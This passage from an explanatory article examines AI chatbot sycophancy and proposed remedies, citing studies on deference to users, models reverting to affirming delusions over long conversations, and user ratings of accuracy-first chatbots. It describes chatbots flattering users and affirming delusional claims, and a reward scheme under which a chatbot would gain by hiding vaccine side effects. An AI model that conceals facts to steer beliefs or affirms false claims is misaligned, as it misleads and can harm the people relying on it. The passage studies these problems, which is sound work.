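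A developer could instead reward a chatbot for how accurate its readers' beliefs end up. A standard penalty is the squared distance between a reader's confidence in the truth and 1. If the flu shot is safe, the undecided reader who sees the fearful user's answer ends at 23% confidence, for a penalty of 0.60. The one who sees the confident user's answer ends at 77%, for a penalty of 0.05, so the average is 0.32. If both saw all ten reports, they would be 69% confident and the average penalty would be 0.09.

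However, when the shot really is safe, the chatbot would do best under this reward by hiding the side effects from everyone. An answer with only reassuring facts has a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for one with all ten reports. Readers would reach the right conclusion from a biased sample, and they might stop trusting the chatbot if they found out. Developers could reduce the incentive to hide side effects by also asking readers how often the shot causes a severe reaction, since someone who had heard only good news would probably get that wrong.

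The reward also requires a known answer, so developers could use it only on settled questions and would have to hope the habit carried over to others. Liang and colleagues had earlier proposed a method based on consequences instead, in which people rate an answer after seeing a simulation of what would happen if they acted on it. A customer shopping for a phone might like the assistant's answer but lower the rating on learning that the phone doesn't support 5G. The method suits purchases better than beliefs like Torres's, which have no clear outcome of this kind.

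Models might still defer to users even if their reward did not depend on approval. Shapira and colleagues told models that their score depended only on correctness and varied who would see the answer. The models moved towards the user's wrong answer about as often when only a private grader would see the reply as when the user would. The researchers conclude that models partly treat a user's opinion as evidence and give it too much weight.

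### Corrections that fade

Remedies that work on single answers may not last through a long conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) used simulated users to present delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5 and to models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The models correctly criticized the claims in isolation but affirmed the same claims in conversation. They explicitly disagreed when instructed at the fourth turn to be honest, and also when told that their engagement had made the user more confident. In both cases they went back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

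The experiment was small, and most of the interventions used only Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra suspects, but did not test, that a model's own earlier validating messages outweigh a brief correction. The explanation fits the logs that Mehta and colleagues analyzed, where chatbots' earlier delusional messages had the strongest overall influence on their later ones.

Not all models drift this way. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) also examined how conversation history affects chatbots' responses to delusional beliefs. According to 404 Media, the models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as conversations went on. The newest GPT model and Claude were the safest, and Grok and Gemini did worst.

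If the conversation itself corrupts the answer, a system could send the user's latest claim to a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation, and include that copy's assessment in the reply. The system would probably have to do this repeatedly, since the corrections in Luthra's test soon wore off.

### The costs of a less agreeable chatbot

A chatbot that defers less to users may also respond less to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion that was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 followed it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Within a single model, the more that instructions to resist the user reduced deference, the more they also reduced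 updating on reliable sources. A chatbot with this problem could ignore a retrieved document that corrects its mistake.

Users may also dislike a chatbot that puts accuracy before agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for another answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But the human participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

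The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. A company could therefore probably remove exaggerated flattery without losing approval, but it might lose some if it made a chatbot less agreeable than its usual training leaves it. It is less clear how much approval it would lose through remedies that change which facts a chatbot selects. The accuracy-first version was instructed to point out problems in the user's reasoning and to disagree when appropriate, and people may have disliked being contradicted. A chatbot could politely tell the fearful user about the large trial as well as the allergic reaction without contradicting her.
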